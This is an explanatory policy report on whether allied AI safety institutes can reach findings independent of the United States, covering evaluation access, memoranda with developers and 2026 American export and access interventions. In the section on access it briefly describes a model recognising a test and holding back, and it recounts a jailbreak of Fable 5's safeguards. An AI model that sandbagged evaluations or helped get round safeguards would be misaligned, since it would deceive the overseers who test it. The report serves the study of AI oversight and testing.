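# Whether allied AI safety institutes can diverge from the United States

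## The institutes, their leading partner and what divergence means

AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence models and advise governments on what those models can do and how they might cause harm. Britain and the United States set up the first two in 2023. Japan, Canada and Australia followed with their own, and the European Union gave the work to its AI Office. All six focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make most of these models.

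This puts the five allied institutes (British, Japanese, Canadian, Australian and European) in an awkward position. In an opinion article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Marta Granados Hernández wrote that governments do not want to depend on companies' claims about their own models or on classified assessments from the US government. Yet the models come from American companies working under American policy. Whether an allied institute can reach a different finding from Washington's is therefore a practical question, and the answer can change from one stage of the work to the next.

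### Six testing bodies

The American institute, originally the US AI Safety Institute, is now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or US CAISI (Canada's institute has the same initials). Britain's institute, UK AISI, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a brief published by the Centre for Future Generations in about September 2024, compares how the older bodies started. It treats the EU AI Office as an outlier because only that office has regulatory powers, which it uses to enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The brief expresses doubt that the office could also do an institute's scientific work. More than a hundred days after its launch, the office still had no chief scientist and no head for its safety unit.

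| Body | Parent | Founded | Money and staff | Legal powers | Early access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 2023 | £100m at the start; £120m more in October 2026; over 100 technical staff | None over developers | Yes, including GPT-5 and Claude Mythos |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | 2024 | €46.5m at the start | Enforces the AI Act | None to Claude Mythos |
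| Japan's institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | 2024 | Unclear in 2024 | None | None to Claude Mythos |
| Canada's institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | 2024 | C$50m over 2024–2029 | None | None to Claude Mythos |
| Australia's institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced in 2025 | No detailed plans in 2024 | None | None to Claude Mythos |
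| US CAISI | National Institute of Standards and Technology, Commerce Department | 2023 | About $15m in fiscal 2026 | None | Yes, by agreement with developers |

The sums are hard to compare. Britain's first £100 million was an initial investment, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the further £120 million, so neither figure is a yearly budget. For US CAISI, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counted a $10 million appropriation plus half of a two-year $10 million loan. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, and the think tank estimated that everything the government expects of the centre would cost $84 million a year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a congressional committee backed a bill in June that would write the centre into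 law and authorise $20 million a year, which the bill's sponsor called "insufficient".

So the leading partner's testing body is rather poorly funded. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. Washington's influence comes from the companies on its soil and its power over them, so an ally that follows its lead is unlikely to be doing so because US CAISI has the better laboratory. In October 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed press reports that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. The reversal restored Britain's position, but it also confirmed that another government could decide whether the best-funded allied institute could test those models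 at all.

Early access means access to a model before its public release. The AI Security Institute advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits, and it did test GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025. The evidence on the other four allied bodies covers only one model. Granados Hernández wrote that UK AISI was the only non-American body with access to judge the safety of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had deemed too dangerous to release. Developers may have given bodies in Tokyo or Brussels early access to other models.

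### What evaluators find

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as an empirical assessment of an AI system's safety properties, capabilities and risks. In red-teaming, evaluators play the attacker and try to make the model do what its developer has forbidden. In capability benchmarking, they give it a fixed series of tasks and count the ones it completes. They can also study the risks in a single field, such as medicine, where a mistake that looks minor on a general test may hurt a patient.

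The institutes usually report a capability or a weakness. UK AISI, for example, compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which companies keep to themselves. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. By CEPA's account, it also found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, all of which were fixed before release. Even in its warning about Claude Mythos, the institute was reporting a capability, that the model could hack into critical infrastructure previously thought secure.

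Declaring a model safe would take much more. Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to use that ability once, but a failed attempt may only mean that they tested it badly. The Institute for Progress points out that performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software and tools that testers build around a model, and that finding the best arrangement takes experimentation. Scores can also mislead. Evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem properly, stumbled on the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. UK AISI also has no power to issue licences or impose decisions on companies or governments.

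Institutes do sometimes judge risk across the whole field rather than pass or fail a particular model. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could advance faster than human control. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports UK AISI's assessment that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

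### The Network

A group of governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes started later that year. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia joined before it had an institute. Germany and Italy had joined the Seoul agreement but were not founding members of the network.

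The Network has never required its members to agree. The Seoul text committed them to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but the Centre for Future Generations observed that each institute could largely decide what this meant and how to pursue it. Their most substantial common work has been joint testing, in which two or more institutes divide or repeat the work on the same model. The Network published three such exercises, dated November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The United States took no part in the third. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise, but the Network still exists and has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since late 2025. It gives an allied institute nine other bodies to exchange information with, only one of them American.

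### Independence and two kinds of authority

Adan and colleagues set three conditions for an independent evaluation. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate them, without undue influence from the developer or whoever provides the infrastructure for the test. They must be able to run the tests and repeat them. The institution must also be able to keep this up over time. All three conditions are necessary, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, an institute might be free to publish whatever it likes but have access to models only through an agreement that is due to expire in the spring. Another might own a computing centre but need a developer's approval for everything it publishes.

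That definition does not mention foreign governments. The omission matters less than it might seem, because a government that can order companies to withhold a model is in effect one of the providers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*, asking that auditors be free from "commercial or political influence". They have private auditors in mind, and no allied institute could meet that standard literally. UK AISI is a directorate of a ministry, and the AI Office is part of the European Commission. A more reasonable test is whether such a body is independent of Washington, which it can be while still answering to its own minister.

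To see where independence is lost, Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of power over an evaluation. *Design authority* is the power to decide what evaluators test, how they score it and how they read the results. Its stronger form, framework authority, is the power to set the rules, including what counts as harm, which metrics and automated scorers to use and how to analyse the output. Its weaker form, content authority, is the power to supply tasks, data or translations within rules that somebody else has set. *Infrastructure authority* is control of the things a test runs on (model access, computing power, data and money) and of the terms on which evaluators get them.

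Different organizations often control the two. Masakhane, an African research community, had full design authority over Uhura, a benchmark it created in six African languages, but it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through those companies' online services, with free credits from OpenAI. Adan and colleagues rate its independence as partial, since the companies could have stopped the work by cutting off access. They rate the independence of Sunbird AI in Uganda as high, because it designed its own study of speech recognition and paid for about 20 hours of processor time from a foundation grant.

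These ratings follow the rule that an evaluator holds infrastructure authority only if it controls the resources for the funded period and no provider can withdraw them at will. A grant meets this standard, while a company's free credits count as partial authority. By the same reasoning, an allied institute's early access under a voluntary agreement would count as partial at best, even if the relationship is friendly.

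Across the twelve African projects in the study, design authority alone never raised independence above partial. This is thin evidence for a general law, because twelve cases are few and the authors concede that the result is partly built into their definitions, which count being able to run tests as part of independence. But poverty does not explain the pattern, because they found a similar division of roles in the Network's joint tests, among mostly rich members.

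Control of access can also affect what an institute reports. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually share non-public information with outside assessors through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An institute may therefore write every test itself and still not be free to disclose the results.

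### Four levels of divergence

An allied institute can diverge from the United States only if there is an American position, and it is not always clear where to find one. US CAISI used to publish its evaluations. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that the centre had been ordered to stop, and it had stopped by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Under an executive order of 2 June, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency were to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The head of the National Security Agency decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. An allied institute may therefore differ from an American finding that it has not seen or is not allowed to quote.

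Where both sides have a position, they can differ at any of four levels: the measurement, the interpretation of the risk, the publication, and the government's action. In an invented example, an American company is about to release a model called Heron.

The two sides may get different numbers. US CAISI gives Heron 100 tasks that involve breaking into computer networks, allows two hours for each and records 30 successes. Japan's institute gives it the same tasks with better tools and a ten-hour limit, and records 55. Neither has made a mistake, because they measured the same model under different conditions. Somebody then has to argue about which conditions are closer to a real attack.

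In another case, both institutes record 55 but disagree about what it means. American officials note that nobody was defending the simulated networks and conclude that Heron adds little to what skilled criminals can already do. Canada's institute has reason to think that many small Canadian hospitals have nobody watching their networks either, so it sees the same result as a serious danger.

Third, they may agree about the number and the danger but disagree about who should be told. For example, Washington might classify the result, while UK AISI publishes a summary before the release so that hospitals and banks can prepare.

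Governments decide what action to take, and they may diverge even when their institutes agree. Given the same findings, the United States allows Heron's release, while Australia keeps Heron off its government computers until the company adds safeguards.

Agreement or disagreement at one level need not carry over to the next. Officials might find 30 successes as alarming as 55, and governments with identical evidence may act differently because their laws differ. An institute also needs different things at each level. It cannot produce its own measurement without access to the model, and infrastructure authority matters most at this level. Without that access, competent staff can still study American figures and reach a different conclusion about the risk, although they must then trust those figures. Whether the institute may publish depends on contracts and secrecy rules. Every institute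 except the EU AI Office can only advise on what action to take.

### Agreement is not dependence

Repeated agreement with Washington is weak evidence on its own that an institute lacks independence. If Heron can break into hospital networks, two competent laboratories will both find that it can, and the second shouldn't be considered less independent for reporting it. Disagreement is also weak evidence of independence, because an institute may get a different result if it tested an older version of the model or built poor tools.

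The question is whether the institute could have said otherwise. Adan and colleagues treat independence as this kind of capacity and make it checkable by asking whether evaluators can choose what to test without a provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue from one model release to the next, and probe a model aggressively without risking their access to it. Contracts, funding terms and past publications can partly answer these questions.

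Public documents do not always show why an institute acts as it does. There is no record of Canada running a model in any of the Network's joint tests, and Adan and colleagues cannot tell whether it lacked the means or had agreed to specialise in other work. Pressure is even harder to trace. Adan and colleagues cite the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker, who argues that people who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings even when nobody censors them. An institute in that position is free to contradict the company, and through it Washington, but may lose access to the next model.

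## Agreeing early access with American developers

UK AISI gets models before their release by asking developers for them, because it has no legal power to demand them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could change this. In October 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied to a parliamentary question about compulsory testing that the institute tests models before and after release in "voluntary collaboration" with developers, and that it had tested more than 30 since 2023 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

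### From summit promises to memoranda

The practice began with an announcement in June 2023 by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. That November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, a group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. Neither step legally required developers to provide access.

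Sixteen companies went further on paper in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They promised to assess the risks of their models and to consider outside evaluations where appropriate. They listed independent third parties, their home governments and other bodies those governments approved of as possible evaluators. OpenAI's home government is the United States, so it could keep this promise without ever showing a model to the British government. The American and British institutes also signed a partnership in 2024. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said in a Department of Commerce statement that it would help them "conduct more robust evaluations", but it did not oblige any company to supply a model to either government.

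In 2025 UK AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three companies: *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* in February, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* in July, and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* in December. All three are short and mostly about public services, science and economic growth, but each has a passage on security.

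| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise concerning UK AISI | Continued joint research on capabilities and security risks | Collaboration that "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information | "Priority technical access" to frontier models, joint research, exchange of technical information |
| Timing of access | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing beyond the word "priority" |
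| Depth of access | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing beyond the word "technical" |
| Confidentiality | Nothing | Nothing | Privacy rules for personal data; nothing on test results |
| Withdrawal | Not binding; no notice period | Not binding; no notice period | Not binding; runs for 36 months; no notice period |

Only Google DeepMind promised access to its models, and the word "priority" in that promise is vague. The company could arguably keep its promise by giving UK AISI unlimited queries to a model on the morning of its public release. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* called the OpenAI text "nebulous and non-committal" and noted that it left Britain as free as the company. The government could still accept a deal on Claude if Anthropic offered one.

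The access companies give depends little on this wording. Anthropic's memorandum does not mention testing before release, yet *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, recounts that the company gave UK AISI early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind had worked with the institute for two years, including on model testing, before it signed anything about priority access. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research memorandum that builds on that testing and covers shared data and joint publications. Its first research topics are ways to monitor a model's written reasoning and the effects of AI on the economy.

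The working terms of a test are therefore probably in other documents. All three memoranda allow separate binding agreements, which could include confidentiality contracts. Developers seldom publish such contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether UK AISI gets a model for three days or three weeks, or whether the company can object to a sentence in the results.

### What each kind of access allows a tester to conclude

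These details greatly affect the quality of a finding. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented American model from the previous section, is negotiating with UK AISI over a test of the model's hacking skills.

An institute and a developer would first have to agree how much of the model's workings testers may see. In the simplest arrangement, testers send requests and read the answers, much as a paying customer would. A single success proves that the model has an ability, but after a failure the testers cannot tell whether it lacked the skill, refused, or recognised the test and held back. Testers who can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, can sometimes tell which of these happened, although that reasoning may not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

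Access to the internals means access to the model's parameters and the calculations it performs as it runs. Testers could then retrain a copy of Heron on hacking tasks to see whether a hidden ability emerges, or look for internal signs that it detects when it is being tested. A clean result would be stronger evidence than one obtained without this access, but it wouldn't be proof, because researchers can read only part of what goes on inside a model.

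Brundage and colleagues sort outside assessments into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much the assessor has to take on trust. At the first level, which they call the peak of current practice, assessors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, assessors see more non-public material and also examine how the company is run. Assessors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues judge that neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. So even an institute with unusually good access has to trust the developer on some points, including whether the model it received is the one customers will get.

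One way to rely less on that trust is to put people inside the companies. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that independent experts should check how developers manage risk, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Embedded staff could watch a model during training and question the engineers, which nobody can do through a remote connection from London. But they would need the company's permission to work on its premises.

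The negotiators would then have to decide whether to switch off Heron's safeguards for testing. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters, which are separate programs that screen what goes in and what comes out. Suppose that Heron completes 55 of 100 hacking tasks without safeguards and 5 with them. The first number measures what the model is capable of, and roughly what someone who stole it could do. The second measures how much help a casual user would get. UK AISI might mistake the effect of the safeguards for a lack of hacking ability if it tested only the version with them, and it couldn't say how exposed the public was if it tested only the version without them.

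With both versions, testers can also measure how much protection the safeguards add. If two experts need four days to find a wording that brings the score back up to 50, the safeguards delay a skilled attacker by about four days. Narayan described this kind of work in an April 2026 answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that the institute assesses safeguards with companies and suggests mitigations. Cooperation helps because testers who know how the filters work can find holes faster, but they are then imitating an attacker who knows more than most real ones.

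Longer tests are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. Suppose Heron succeeds at a difficult attack in one attempt out of ten, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that testers see only failures in *n* attempts is 0.9 to the power *n*, which is about 59% for five attempts and about 4% for thirty. A single attempt on a large simulated network can take hours, and testers also need time to build tools and read through the results, so a few extra weeks can make a negative result reliable enough to use.

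Small samples also make success rates uncertain. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a version of Mythos Preview completed one of UK AISI's simulated networks, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. This shows that the model can complete the network, but the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, using the usual 95% confidence interval.

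The same result shows why it matters which version is tested. The first model to complete Cooling Tower was a newer checkpoint (a saved state of a model during development) than the Mythos Preview that the institute had tested around a month earlier. The earlier results were accurate for that version but understated what the newer checkpoint could do.

The negotiators therefore face a trade-off over when to test. If UK AISI tests Heron two months before release, the developer has time to fix what it finds, but may go on training the model and change its abilities. If the institute waits for the final version, its results will describe the product people use, but there may be no time to act on them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every finding to come with stated conditions and to lapse when those conditions no longer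 hold. For Heron, a sensible agreement would provide for a long test of an early version, a short repeat on the final one and a written list of the changes between them.

A developer can also cause allies' findings to differ by giving them different terms of access. If US CAISI had Heron for a month without safeguards and UK AISI had it for a week with them, UK AISI would probably report that the model was less dangerous than US CAISI had found.

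### The American agreements

US CAISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It announced that it would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release, and that it planned to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies. The announcement was clearer about timing than any of the three British memoranda of the following year.

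Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements with US CAISI in May 2026. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) says the agreements provide for reviews before release. Outsiders have had little chance to study the details. That month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

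All five agreements are voluntary. Transformer notes that nobody at the companies, or elsewhere in the federal government, has a legal duty to listen to US CAISI. Its formal position is therefore much the same as UK AISI's, but American companies have more reason to stay on good terms with it because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. This effect is easy to overstate, because Transformer reports that US CAISI was only peripherally involved in that decision, even though it seems to have tested the model a few days earlier.

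US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and published few of them. This figure isn't directly comparable to the more than 30 models that Narayan counted for Britain, because one model can go through several evaluations. System cards, the documents in which developers report the tests done on a new model, allow a better comparison. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by US CAISI.

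This is good evidence that the British work is useful to developers, but weaker evidence that the American work is not. US CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately, or may have spent its time measuring capabilities instead of attacking safeguards. It also has less than a third of UK AISI's staff.

### Whether good testing secures access

Some people believe that UK AISI's skill gives it leverage over developers, because a company about to release a powerful model wants to know how criminals might misuse it, and the institute is unusually good at finding out. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release. They also point out that several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Stephenson Harwood adds that UK AISI has run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it can compare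 a new model directly with its predecessors. A new competitor would struggle to reproduce that record, because developers retire their old models.

The system cards support this argument. Developers published UK AISI's findings in them without having to, presumably because outside scrutiny makes a release look more responsible.

But developers who want an institute's findings don't have to act on them. In a House of Lords exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer complained that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both. The complaint proves less than the peer wanted, since determined experts can get around most safeguards and a company may fix the worst holes and accept the rest. It does show that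 the company makes the final decision. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the public and company assessments differ.

A developer that stopped cooperating would face no penalty under the memoranda. The government also gave up one of its few means of pressure, which was to use its position as a large customer to favour companies that submit their models for testing. DSIT agreed with Google DeepMind that taking part would "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competitive process, and the Anthropic and OpenAI texts also leave future procurement unaffected. There are good reasons for such clauses, because a ministry should not hand out contracts as rewards, but they allow a company to refuse a test without hurting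 its next bid for government work.

Developers can also find testers elsewhere. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe growing competition from other public bodies and from American non-profit organisations. A company that dropped UK AISI would lose a good set of tests and perhaps some of its reputation, but that loss is modest compared with the trouble its own government could cause.

Events in September 2026 were a fair test of the two arguments. UK AISI was no worse at its job than it had been in the spring, but Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it after a White House request (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Access returned after 17 days, and Narayan credited close work with the US government. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on other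 people's technology. Technical quality seems to explain why developers share models when they are free to choose, and perhaps why British ministers had something worth lobbying for, but it did not stop Anthropic from complying with the White House request.

Keeping its access by being useful to developers could also influence what UK AISI works on. A developer benefits most from a private list of weaknesses that it can fix before release, and much less from a public warning that its model is dangerous, even if the warning is correct. The institute therefore has a reason to do more private reporting. Joint publications with Google DeepMind strengthen that incentive, because they make UK AISI a co-author with a company whose models it tests. There is no evidence that UK AISI has softened a finding for this reason.

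Britain could discourage refusals without passing a law. A memorandum could require a company to give notice and written reasons before withholding a model, and to say publicly at each release whether UK AISI had tested the model. The institute could in turn state which version it had received, for how many days and with which safeguards. A company could still stop cooperating, but customers and members of Parliament would know that it had.

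## When the US government decides who tests first

In 2026, American officials intervened several times in decisions about who could use or test new models. Only the June ban on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, was a legal order. The others were either requests or interventions that officials deny, but developers generally went along with them.

| Date in 2026 | American step | Order or request | Legal basis | What followed |
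|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Early look at new models for the US government | Request | Executive order creating a voluntary process | No working process by late June |
| 12 June | Foreign nationals barred from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Order | Export control law, in a disputed reading | Anthropic shut off both models for everyone |
| By 25 June | GPT-5.6 limited to approved partners | Request | None given | OpenAI agreed |
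| 26 and 30 June | Ban relaxed, then lifted | Changes to the order | Export control law | Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
| July | Government approval of partner lists | Disputed | None given | Unclear |
| By 24 September | New models kept from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them | Request | None given | Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1; OpenAI did not comment |
| By 11 October | September request reversed | Withdrawal of a request | None needed | UK AISI tested a pre-release Mythos 5.2 |

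### The June ban

In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in its client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and that Anthropic distributed it less widely.

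Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

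The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traced it to an Amazon researcher, whose finding reached officials through the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models could also find.

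According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This broader reason would apply to any model good enough at hacking, whether or not someone had found a jailbreak. The White House used it again in September.

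It is unclear whether the US government had approved the release beforehand. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and agreed to its deployment, according to the Miami Herald. The official who spoke to Axios said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause. Both sources were anonymous and had reason to favor their own version. Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds after hearing from Amazon.

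UK AISI and the US government had both attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so the ban came too late to prevent a British test, but it made a second one difficult. The licence requirement covered foreign governments, and no public account mentions an exemption for UK AISI. Commerce thought the jailbreak serious enough to cut off foreign users everywhere, while Anthropic thought it minor. UK AISI had just worked on the same safeguards and could have given a useful third opinion, but it would have needed Commerce's permission to run the model.

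The EU was in a worse position. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and the ban took that access away within days.

Commerce relaxed the ban in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and he dropped the licence requirement for a list of them. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and agencies, all American. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, so a Canadian engineer at a company on the list could use Mythos 5 while a British evaluator at UK AISI still needed a licence. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Commerce lifted the remaining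 restrictions. Fable 5 returned to public use the next day, and UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the government had applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

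Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the legal backing appears "novel and uncertain". Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but his letter applied it to every foreign national, including Britons. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It looks like a better fit, but it does not settle what Anthropic would have been exporting.

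Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer without ever seeing the model's parameters or code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations and has said that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it.

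Commerce could answer that ordinary use gradually transfers the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a very large number of Fable's answers (a practice called distillation). The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can work backwards from a finished program to its source code, with difficulty, but the regulations do not count handing over the program as a deemed export.

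Others thought Commerce had a better case. An analysis in Lawfare, a site on national security law, found "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the ban, in contrast to the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That is a modest endorsement, and Commerce could still have lost in court. Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June about what the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called a significant new application of export controls, and the company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the ban a week later.

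Commerce's case that access to a model counts as a release of technology is weakest when allied institutes test by remote queries, because this resembles ordinary use. But the Harvard essay accepts that giving a foreigner a model's parameters probably is a release, and testers need the parameters to retrain a copy of the model. If UK AISI negotiated that access, it would get better evidence but would also give the US government a clearer legal right to stop the work.

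The procedure also gave allies little chance to object. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. S&P Global (2026) reported that the June letter had no interagency review. The State Department, which manages relations with Britain and the EU, therefore had no formal opportunity to raise the harm to allies. When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own technical analysis, Kessler pointed to US CAISI. But Transformer reported that US CAISI had been only peripherally involved.

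### Requests after the ban

While the ban was still in force, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

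No law required OpenAI to agree. The executive order of 2 June calls for a voluntary process in which developers give the government up to 30 days with a new model before its release, and it disclaims any intention to create a licensing regime. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI's executives pointed out that even this process did not exist yet. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 listed vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered, so the limit doesn't seem to have kept British testers out.

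In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies could have the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI those of a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) says that both lists now need government approval through a new programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official denied this, saying that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Benzinga, *Trump Administration Seeks Control*).

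These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If a company submits its partner list for approval without being legally required to, an official can truthfully say that the company made the decision. Companies also had a strong reason to cooperate. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the executive order. His statement is better evidence than the anonymous quotations because he is a senior official and spoke on the record.

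The July reports concerned access for partners who would use the models to defend their systems, and none of the reports mentions UK AISI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes this access from that of governments and independent evaluators, although all three had come to depend on decisions about American national security. Under the executive order, the US government gets its preview before any other trusted partner, and a classified threshold determines which models qualify.

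On 4 August US officials met technology companies to finalise a security review for new models. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), the review would cover only closed models, and it was uncertain whether the White House would publish the details. If it did not, an allied institute that had to wait for the review would not know what it involved or when it was likely to finish.

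### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It made the model available only to "a set of US organisations" and said it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. UK AISI did test OpenAI's Astra model, which came out on 3 September.

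The explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. According to Stan, a senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

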